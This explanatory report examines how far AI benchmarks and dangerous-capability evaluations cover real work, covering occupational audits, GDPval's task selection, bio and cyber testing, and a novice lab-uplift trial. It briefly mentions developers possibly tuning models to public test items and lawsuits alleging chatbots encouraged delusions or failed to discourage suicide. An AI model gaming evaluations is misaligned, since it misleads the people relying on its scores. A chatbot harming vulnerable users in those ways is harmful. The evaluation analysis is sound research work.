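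Passing five items is also weak evidence that a system can do a task. If a system can do 55% of all the assignments that fall under the task, the chance that it passes five randomly chosen ones is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. A perfect score therefore doesn't quite rule out a system that fails almost half the time. Five is a reasonable minimum for counting a task as tested, but an employer would want many more before relying on the result.

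Mercor estimates that Americans spend about 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. It combined its own labels with time estimates by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Those time estimates are unreliable for care work, but errors in them affect the total only for occupations with some covered tasks. If benchmarks cover none of an occupation's tasks, all its hours are uncovered, however the workers divide their day. Most occupations with some covered tasks are desk jobs, where the time estimates are more reliable.

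Manual and care work alone can't account for the 90%. If headcount is a fair guide to hours, the ten families in the table's last row contribute at most 44 of the 90 percentage points. The other 46 must come from the remaining 12 families, which have 56% of employees. Benchmarks therefore miss more than four-fifths of the hours in these 12 families, which cover fields such as teaching, nursing, sales, management and office work.

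Within desk work, benchmarks give the most coverage to occupations with the largest wage bills. They cover many of the lawyers' tasks that language models could help with, but hardly any similar tasks done by legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor fitted a statistical model to all the tasks and found that coverage is more likely for tasks that language models could speed up and for tasks in occupations with larger wage bills. It concludes that AI developers are concentrating on the largest labour markets first. That may be true, but Mercor also preferred economically valuable tasks when it chose the benchmarks, which could explain part of the pattern.

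Mercor calls its results provisional for several reasons. It used only 29 of the existing benchmarks, so true coverage is higher by an unknown amount. It capped the number of benchmarks per job family to keep software and research from dominating the list, which understates coverage in those fields. It also left out benchmarks on which the best systems already score close to the maximum. If those tests contain easier work, such as routine clerical tasks, the map will show gaps where developers have moved on to harder problems.

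Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. According to its website, it connects experts in hundreds of professional fields with leading AI companies, and it runs its own benchmarks, called APEX. It sells expert-written test data, so a map that shows many gaps helps advertise its product. The 29 benchmarks include APEX, which has some private items, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the map. To its credit, Mercor discloses the limits, and the basic finding doesn't depend on Mercor alone, but the exact figure of 90% needs an independent check.

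### Why the audits' figures differ

| Audit | Benchmarks | What gets a label | What counts as coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 43, agentic | Single items | One item | 13 of 23 job families, 35 of 41 activities |
| Hudson | 452, all kinds | Whole benchmarks | One benchmark | 24 of 41 activities |
| Mercor | 29, agentic | Single items | Five items per task | 208 of 923 occupations, 924 of 18,797 tasks |

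Hudson's study and the one by Wang and colleagues are the most directly comparable because both use the same 41 activities. Hudson includes ten times as many benchmarks but finds less coverage, partly because he labels each benchmark by what it mainly measures. This misses occasional items about other activities, which Wang and colleagues capture by labelling every item. Hudson's collection also consists largely of question sets, which involve fewer activities than agentic tasks do.

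Two figures on legal work seem to conflict but can both be correct. Wang and colleagues call the field sparsely covered, with 0.3% of labels, while five of the seven legal occupations count as covered on Mercor's map. But 0.3% of 19,179 is about 58 labels, enough to put several legal tasks over Mercor's threshold if the labels were concentrated on those tasks. Mercor also chose its benchmarks for breadth, which makes small fields like law more likely to count as covered.

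For the same reason, nobody should calculate representation ratios from Mercor's map. By limiting the number of software benchmarks, Mercor deliberately changed the shares that such a ratio would measure. The ratio of 13 for computing has a milder version of this problem because it depends on which 43 benchmarks Wang and colleagues found and how many tasks they drew from each. If they had left out ColBench, for example, the ratio would probably be lower.

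Subtracting one audit's figure from another's doesn't show whether coverage is improving. Measuring the change would require applying the same labelling model, categories and threshold to the benchmarks of both years. Wang and colleagues plan to add new benchmarks to their website and Mercor plans to update its map, so a comparable series over time may eventually exist.

The audits' agreement about manual and care work is also weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. All three rely on O*NET, and Mercor borrowed its method from Wang and colleagues. More importantly, all three start from tests of language models and software agents. Wang and colleagues added two physical benchmarks, but all three audits leave out most robotics research. The audits are good evidence that the tests behind most claims about AI and jobs omit tasks such as bricklaying and bathing people, but they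 can't show how well robots would do those tasks.

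## Checking what the main capability benchmarks contain

The audits cover many benchmarks together, but readers usually see one score at a time. To judge a score, they need to know whose work the tasks come from, which tasks the developers kept, and under what conditions the system does them. Most of this is in the benchmark's documentation, though sometimes only in an appendix.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agentic benchmark and looks at earlier ones. Some of the earlier teams had picked tasks from records of their own computer use, so their benchmarks sample the daily lives of computer scientists.

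Test conditions are easier to check. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists the input, the answer format and the number of tasks for each test the company runs. A test that takes text and files as input and a document as the answer can't include physical tasks. The task counts also show whether testers left any tasks out. Mercor runs 213 of the 220 public tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's set of workplace tasks, because the other seven require someone to judge a video or an archive file.

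### Exams and coding tests

For years the best-known scores came from exams. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, has 2,500 harder questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built a workplace benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, matched both to a list of 55 fields of computer-based work. MMLU overlaps with 26 of the fields and Humanity's Last Exam with 20, compared with 16 for GDPval and five for SWE-bench.

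By this count, which measures topics, a multiple-choice exam is broader than a benchmark built from workplace tasks. A question about medicine counts towards a medical field even though answering such questions is not a doctor's job. Sun and colleagues estimate that an MMLU item takes seconds and a GDPval item takes hours or days.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from open-source projects, so even within software it leaves out work on companies' private code. The original version uses only Python, and a later version adds about 300 tasks in nine other languages. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the most widely used version had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

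One current successor is FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists it as a related test with 132 private tasks from real open-source projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A maintainer's approval is closer to what an employer wants than passing automatic tests, but the tasks still come from open-source contributors.

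### Legal and medical tests

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. It has 1,749 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, and every answer is a document a lawyer would write, such as a memo, contract, court filing or marked-up draft. Legal practice also includes work that leaves no document to grade, such as questioning a witness or calming an angry client.

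OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health. A follow-up, HealthBench Professional (April 2026), has 525 conversations that clinicians had with a version of ChatGPT made for them. The clinicians asked for advice on patients' care and for help with writing, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote the grading criteria for both benchmarks.

The benchmark therefore samples clinicians' work, as physicians judge it. Clinicians can include nurses, but the term doesn't normally cover home care aides. The format also limits the sample to the parts of clinical work that someone can type into a chat window. If a nurse asks how to treat a pressure sore, the benchmark tests the advice but not the work of cleaning and dressing the sore. The 525 conversations also don't show what clinicians usually ask, because about a third are deliberate attempts to provoke a bad answer,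 and OpenAI selected examples that were hard for its own models.

### How GDPval selected its tasks

GDPval is the best-known attempt to choose tasks systematically from the economy, and it had the widest coverage in the audit by Wang and colleagues. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a selection process with several stages, each of which removes manual and care work.

GDPval's tasks come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and together make up about 76% of output. Construction, transport, farming, and hotels and restaurants are not among these sectors.

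GDPval covers the five occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, among those it classes as at least 60% digital. Retail has only four, presumably because no fifth occupation qualified. The manufacturing occupations are supervisors, buyers, stock clerks and two kinds of engineer, with no machine operators. The healthcare occupations are registered nurses, nurse practitioners, health services managers, medical secretaries and office supervisors.

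The digital requirement must have kept home care aides off the healthcare list, because they would probably have qualified on wages alone. Aides earn about $155 billion in total, more than any occupation on the list except registered nurses, who earn $323 billion. Office supervisors are second on the list, at $107 billion.

Professionals with at least four years' experience in each occupation then wrote tasks based on their own work. An AI model flagged any tasks that people don't do mainly on a computer, but the experts made the final decision. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive unwritten know-how, personal data or proprietary software. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, and five per occupation are public.

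Wages determined which 44 occupations GDPval includes, but each occupation has the same number of tasks, so the average score isn't weighted by wages. Registered nurses earn about 11% of the roughly $3 trillion paid to these occupations and concierges earn 0.06%, yet each occupation has 2.3% of the tasks.

### Covering an occupation by its paperwork

Xu and colleagues also used O*NET and wage data to choose occupations, and registered nursing was among the candidates that employed many people and paid well. They dropped it because it requires extensive physical labour, which a purely digital benchmark can't test. Patwardhan and colleagues kept nursing, so by their measure at least 60% of it is digital, although hardly any nurses have jobs that allow regular telework.

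The difference comes from how GDPval measures digital work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each O*NET task as digital or not. Each task then got a weight based on O*NET's ratings of its frequency, importance and relevance:

weight = (frequency ÷ 7 + importance ÷ 5 + relevance ÷ 100) ÷ 3.

An occupation's digital share is the weight of its digital tasks divided by the weight of all its tasks. The formula leaves out how long a task takes and narrows the differences between tasks. A task that workers do every hour, with top ratings for importance and relevance, has a weight of 1, while one they do a few times a year, with an importance of 3 and a relevance of 60, still has a weight of about 0.5. The share is therefore close to a simple count of task statements, and an occupation with many short record-keeping tasks can pass even if its workers spend most of their shift on their feet.

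Patwardhan and colleagues checked their measure against an established classification of work. As expected, occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on analytical work and lower on manual work. This suggests that the measure is reasonable on average, but it is weak evidence of how well the measure works for a mixed occupation such as nursing.

The website AI World gives a nursing care plan as an example of the work GDPval tests, and a system can write one from notes. Of the nursing duties described earlier, GDPval's rules allow record-keeping. They exclude lifting and hands-on use of equipment because these are physical work, and comforting a family because it depends on communication between people.

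GDPval tests even record-keeping only in part, because it supplies all the necessary information with the request. Somebody has already examined the patient, noticed what matters and written it down. A nursing professional quoted by Patwardhan and colleagues praised the healthcare tasks for requiring "a keen ear for the physician's words", clinical accuracy and professional formatting. These matter in a hospital, but they describe documentation better than bedside care.

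Outside healthcare, a public task for audio and video technicians, who set up and run sound and video equipment, also leaves out the manual work. Artificial Analysis reproduces the full request, in which the system plays the technician for a five-member touring band. It has to draw a one-page stage plan showing the microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The band's management sends the plan to each venue before the crew unloads and sets up. The task doesn't include carrying the speakers, running the cables or finding the cause of a hum.

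OpenAI's list of occupations also includes child, family and school social workers, recreation workers, and supervisors of police officers. Under the same rules, a GDPval task can involve writing a social worker's case report but not visiting the child's home.

The tasks are still realistic. Experts gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for how well they represent the occupation's work, and nurses do typically write care plans. But each rating applies to a single task, and 30 typical documents can still leave out most of a nurse's week. Patwardhan and colleagues count 1,470 O*NET tasks, apparently those of the 44 chosen occupations, and the public tasks involve only 208 (14%) of them.

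### Reading GDPval's scores

In OpenAI's own evaluation, professionals from the relevant occupation compare the system's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. In 2025 the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time on the public tasks. By February 2026 the figure had risen to 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

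Artificial Analysis runs a separate ranking that includes models released in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, but two other models are within ten points, well inside the margin of error. The points are Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks competitors by who beats whom. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 1600 points on this scale, so by the usual formula Opus 5.5, with a lead of 266, should win about 82% of their comparisons. The ranking compares AI systems only with each other, so it doesn't measure how many tasks any of them does as well as a person.

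Scores on the public tasks may also overstate what models can do. Mercor made an extended version of GDPval and published results for five models, including Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. The models scored 79% to 86% on the public tasks but 58% to 65% on the extended version. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest of the five scores on the public tasks and the highest on the extended version. Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but the change in ranking suggests that some developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks. Mercor has a commercial interest here too, because it benefits if public tests seem outdated. It also uses an AI judge, so its percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

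When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Workers often get instructions that leave out such details.

### Freelance projects and elite professions

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancers had each worked at least 2,000 hours on the site and earned at least $23,000 there. The average project took them 29 hours and cost the client $600.

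The projects are real, but the selection is narrow because graders must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. This favours multimedia work, such as a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds, or an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Bookkeeping can also be done remotely, but it is harder to judge by eye. Brand and Burnham conclude that far more remote labour exists than the index covers.

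In February 2026, the best system produced work at least as good as the freelancer's on 4% of the index's projects. Anthropic's November announcement gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is a large improvement in multimedia production, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work, and the index contains no work that a person has to do on site.

Mercor's AI Productivity Index, or APEX, began in September 2025 with 400 tasks from four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm, and primary care physician. These jobs are among the best paid in the economy, so the sample is narrower than the index's name suggests. Mercor has since added accounting and software engineering. The agentic version, APEX-Agents, covers only banking, consulting and corporate law. It leaves out primary care, the only one of the original four jobs that involves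 looking after people.

Brand and Burnham also point out that the developers of APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder, which may have made them less like ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on that benchmark in February 2026, at 30%. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% on the software version, APEX-SWE, in June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

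### The "non-physical" industries of Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam aims for much wider coverage. Experts based its 1,490 tasks on projects they had completed. Sun and colleagues started from all 1,016 occupational entries in O*NET and had a small OpenAI model screen out those without suitable digital work. The remaining entries belong to 117 detailed occupations, about 13% of the 867 in the official classification. The team grouped the work of these occupations into 51 fields and added four emerging ones, making 55.

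Sun and colleagues correctly describe the benchmark as the first to cover all 55 industries on their list, but they compiled that list after removing sectors whose main work isn't digital. The benchmark could therefore cover every industry listed without including any roofing, cooking or home care.

The balance within the list is also uneven. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the results page of a company that helped fund the benchmark, breaks down the 122 public tasks in the current version:

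- Business and finance, computing and mathematics, and health and medicine have 19 each.
- The physical and life sciences together have 26.
- Law and education have two each.

The 26 science tasks make up 21% of the total, while the whole life, physical and social science job family accounts for 0.9% of US employees. Education accounts for 1.6% of the tasks and 5.9% of employees.

The field names can mislead in the same way as GDPval's occupations. The sample task under health and medicine is to download public data on lung cancer patients and analyse how long they survived. A medical researcher might do this, but it does not involve caring for patients. One manufacturing task is to simulate how plastic flows into a mould, which an engineer does before factory workers start the machine.

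Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model from October 2026, has the top score on this version. It fully completed 45.9% of the tasks, ahead of Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4%.

### Stated and implied exclusions

Every benchmark has to leave something out, and its score is easier to use when the omissions are stated clearly. The table separates explicit exclusions from those a reader has to infer from the format or source of the tasks.

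| Benchmark | Whose work it samples | What it leaves out | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam | People who take exams, and academic specialists | Everything except answering questions | Implied by the format |
| SWE-bench | Contributors to open-source Python projects | Private company code and all work outside software | Implied by the source of the tasks |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Contributors to open-source projects | Private company code and all work outside software | Implied by the source of the tasks |
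| Harvey LAB | Lawyers in 24 practice areas | Court hearings and client meetings | Implied by the documents it asks for |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians who consult a chatbot | Hands-on treatment and the work of aides | Implied by the format |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals in 44 occupations | Manual work and communication between people | Stated in the paper's limitations |
| Remote Labor Index | Established freelancers, mostly in multimedia | On-site work, and results that graders can't see or hear | On-site work implied by the name, the rest stated |
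| APEX, first version | Bankers, consultants, lawyers and primary care physicians | All other jobs | Implied by the list of jobs |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professionals in 55 digital fields | Sectors whose main work isn't digital | Stated in the definition of its scope |

Other organisations that publish GDPval scores don't always mention that the benchmark excludes manual work. Snorkel AI's page keeps the phrase "non-physical industries", but the short descriptions that Mercor and Artificial Analysis print beside their results mention 44 occupations and nine industries without the 60% rule or the lack of manual work. A reader who sees only those pages and then learns that registered nurses are among the 44 occupations has no reason to suspect that the nursing tasks don't include hands-on patient care.

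## Checking which skills dangerous-capability evaluations test

Dangerous-capability evaluations look for routes to severe harm, so they need to include an occupation only if a harmful act requires its skills, regardless of how many people work in it. Like general benchmarks, they draw on a few highly educated occupations, but that alone doesn't give them the same fault as general benchmarks, which leave out most manual and care work.

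### The domains that developers and governments test

AI developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers three categories of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning research that produces better AI. A model that crosses a threshold in a category is rated High or Critical, and either rating requires extra safeguards. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

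Anthropic tests much the same areas. It blocked tasks in biology and cybersecurity, which it calls high-risk domains, in the general release of Claude Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also assesses automated AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has a somewhat wider remit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The institute's work on human influence included large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, a topic outside OpenAI's three categories.

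| Domain | Typical test | Closest occupation | Where the test takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Explain why a laboratory experiment failed | Virologist | Mostly in writing |
| Cybersecurity | Turn a software flaw into a working attack | Security engineer | In real software |
| Automated AI research | Find the bug in a research experiment | Machine-learning researcher | In real software |
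| Persuasion | Change someone's mind | Political canvasser or salesperson | In conversation with people |

Evaluators usually compare models with skilled professionals. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses experts with PhDs as the standard for biology and chemistry. The institute grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. In 2023, models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks, which require less than a year's experience, and by 2025 they had started to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience.

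Some of the biology tests measure software skills. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether a system can recreate a specialised AI model from limited public information, which is machine-learning engineering work. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, includes writing code to operate a laboratory robot among its tests. A model's biology rating therefore depends partly on how well it programs.

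### Why employment shares are the wrong yardstick

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it poses is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable", according to the text of its framework on the reference site Longterm Wiki. The number of people who do similar work for a living is not one of the criteria.

Of OpenAI's five criteria, only "measurable" is based on convenience. Severity, for example, is a reason to worry about a risk, but a danger is no smaller because it is hard to test. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it can't set a threshold for something nobody can measure, but the criterion still favours skills that are easy to score, as general benchmarks do.

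Dangerous-capability evaluations are better compared with the steps that a harmful outcome requires than with employment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires a workable plan and then some difficult physical work that succeeds 5% of the time. If AI advice raises the chance of a workable plan from 30% to 90%, the overall chance of success rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. If better training or equipment then raised the success rate of the physical work to 50%, the overall chance would be 45%. A test of planning alone would give the same result before and after that second change.

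Cybersecurity tests do well by this standard because an attack on software can take place entirely on a computer. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used web browser while experts supervised without offering ideas. The model found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and the model took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. The test left out physical steps, such as getting into a building, but many attacks don't need them.

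Most steps in AI research are also digital. One OpenAI test uses 41 bugs from the company's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on it. In biology, however, somebody has to do the laboratory work.

### Testing laboratory skill in writing

OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning to work in a laboratory, especially the tacit knowledge that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. But the four evaluations it uses to decide whether a model could help a novice enough to rate High are all sets of written questions:

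| Test | Questions | Expert standard | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The expert standard is roughly the score that only a fifth of experts exceed, except in the tacit knowledge test, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. This matters most in the tacit knowledge test, where 16 of the 54 answers counted as correct were refusals. Without them, the model would have scored well below the experts.

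The experts' scores also show that these questions reveal little about practical skill. On the virology set, 36 virologists averaged 22%, partly because an answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Presumably most of them can run an experiment, whereas GPT-6 Astra, which scored more than twice as high, can't physically handle lab equipment. Although the set may be a good measure of how well a system can advise someone in a laboratory, it is a poor guide to what that person will then manage to do.

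OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution and acknowledged that studies in real laboratories could change its conclusion. Caution makes sense for a company deciding which safeguards to apply, since missing a danger could be far worse than a false alarm. For estimating how likely the harm is, these scores are better treated as an upper limit on the model's knowledge and only indirect evidence of what a novice could do with it.

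The gap is wider at the Critical level. A model can reach this level by helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat or by completing the whole engineering process without human help. In all four of OpenAI's current tests for this level, the model predicts the results of experiments that other people have already run, so none of them tests whether it could run an experiment itself. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four.

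OpenAI has since tried a test that comes closer, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description. In a simulation of an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to design experiments, operate instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes over what would be several weeks of work. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what score would be a cause for concern.

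### Testing novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence about physical work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a Massachusetts research organisation, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus.

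Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

Written tests had suggested a very different result. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The AI group in the trial had access to o3. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made a similar comparison using only computer tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

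In Zhang's study, plausible values for the effect of AI range from 2.63 to 6.87 times. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The two ranges nearly overlap, but don't. The studies had different participants and tasks, which limits the comparison, but the difference is still a good reason not to use written results to predict what people will achieve in a laboratory.

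Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out that AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. It did find signs of a smaller benefit. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

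The trial also left out some steps that a real attempt would require. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks without combining them into one process, so even the nine who succeeded did not show that they could do the whole job.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which was one cause of the low success rates. There is also some support for the more obvious explanation, a lack of manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a physical technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

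One task began with choices that participants could make on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the physical part was 41%. The others may have had a lower rate even with workable plans, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. But bad plans clearly explain some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill.

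Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial therefore can't be used to estimate how much a novice would gain from GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. It was already becoming outdated while it ran, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during its eight weeks.

### Deciding whether physical skill limits the risk

A high score on a written test doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot could do the laboratory work, and reading it that way overstates the risk. But dismissing the score because the model has no hands understates the risk, since other people or machines could do the manual work.

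Trained scientists already have the manual skills, so advice may be all they lack. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. The cases show that some people asking risky questions are not novices, though they don't establish that any of the scientists meant to build a weapon. A trial that excludes experienced people can't measure how much AI helps them.

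Inexperience may also protect less than it seems to. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but experienced people can forget how hard a skill was to learn. Before the Active Site trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

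The trial also gives their argument some support. Nine of 153 people, about 6%, completed the core tasks in eight weeks of half-days without a teacher. A barrier that stops 94% of novices is a serious obstacle for any one person, but it offers much less protection if many people try or if one person can keep trying for years.

Machines can now do some of the physical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock its supplies, and deal with a few breakdowns. The demonstrations involved DNA and similar molecules but no living cells or animals, and they didn't test whether a novice could use the system to do something dangerous. AutoDNA is therefore far from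 a complete substitute for a trained scientist.

Written questions would give little warning if such laboratories became more capable or easier to use. They also wouldn't show how much a model helps when skilled people carry out its ideas. Evaluators can test this directly, as OpenAI did with the company Red Queen Bio when it tried a model's proposed improvements to a common laboratory method in real experiments. To cover the missing steps, evaluators would need to repeat the novice trial with current models, run another with experienced scientists, and test models that control real equipment. Written scores are still useful for detecting changes in the advice a model can give. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the latest outside assessment, found mixed results compared with earlier models and no clear jump in biological capability.

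### Testing for harm when people use AI for care

Chatbots can cause some harms even when no laboratory or attacker is involved. People seek comfort, company and advice from them, as they might from a friend, parent or counsellor. A chatbot in that role can make a lonely person more isolated or give a child dangerous advice.

OpenAI tests for several of these harms. It checks how GPT-6 Astra responds to users under 18 in six areas: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods or dangerous challenges. It also simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with a simulated user who reacts to the model's replies. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all of these areas. The card for two smaller models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also includes a test called MentalHealthBench.

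These tests are separate from the three tracked categories, so no result on them can lead to a High or Critical rating. This may be because OpenAI's criteria call for harms that are instantaneous or irremediable, while emotional dependence usually develops slowly and may be reversible. A suicide is irremediable, but it is a different kind of event from an epidemic. Rare harms can still add up. A chatbot that seriously harmed one in a million of its 500 million users would hurt 500 people.

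The scoring also makes the results hard to interpret. For the simulated conversations, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. If that share were 99% and violations occurred independently, about 40% of conversations with 50 model messages would include at least one violation. Violations probably cluster in a few bad conversations, which would lower the 40% figure, but the published score doesn't show whether they do. OpenAI also warns that it made the tests deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often problems occur in normal use.

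Simulated users also can't become dependent on a model, so the test can show whether the model encourages dependence, for example by presenting itself as a replacement for friends, but not how talking to it every night for a year affects a real person. Measuring that effect would require following users over time and comparing them with similar people who use the model less or not at all.

Lawsuits suggest that harm of this kind is already happening. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. Character.AI,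 a companion service, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026).

The complaints are allegations, and OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The lawsuits also can't show how common such harm is or how often a chatbot caused it. But they are good evidence that the problem is serious enough to test for, and they indicate which situations the tests should include.

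These OpenAI tests don't cover neglect of frail people. Suppose a family relies on an AI assistant to check on an elderly father every morning. The assistant asks whether he has eaten and taken his pills, he says yes out of habit, and it wishes him a good day. Every message complies with the policies, so the conversation would score 100%, even if he has eaten nothing since the day before. If he had fallen and didn't answer, there would be no reply to score, and the test would need to check whether the assistant calls for help.

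A useful test would therefore have to measure what happens to the person, including how many missed meals, missed doses and falls the assistant fails to notice. It would also have to check whether relatives and care workers visit less often once the assistant is there. The complaints that Tech Policy Press describes don't concern this kind of neglect, but their silence is only weak evidence that it is rare, because a frail person who lives alone may be unable to report it.

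## Finding out why the gap exists

Several causes could explain why benchmarks favour professional work, and most predict the same pattern. Bathing a patient is physical, hard to grade, badly paid and of little interest to a software company, so almost any of these causes could explain its absence from benchmarks. Comparing kinds of work that differ in only one or two of these respects is more informative. For example, lawyers and legal secretaries both work mainly with documents, but lawyers earn far more.

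### Language models work through text and screens

A language model can write a letter or click a button, but it needs a robot to fix a tap. This is the simplest explanation for the lack of manual tasks, and some benchmark developers give it. Xu and colleagues dropped nursing because it involves physical labour, and both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam screened out occupations without enough digital work.

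Benchmarks also cover digital work unevenly, so this explanation is incomplete. Wang and colleagues identified 5,806 O*NET tasks that involve using a computer, while Mercor found only 924 tasks of any kind with at least five benchmark items. Even if all 924 involved a computer, about 84% of computer tasks would have fewer than five. The two teams used different collections of benchmarks, so this estimate is rough, but the shortfall is large.

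Management is the clearest counterexample. Most management work is digital, but computing gets about 60 times as many benchmark labels for the same amount of digital work. The study's summary gives a higher count of management labels, but even with that count, computing gets 24 times as many.

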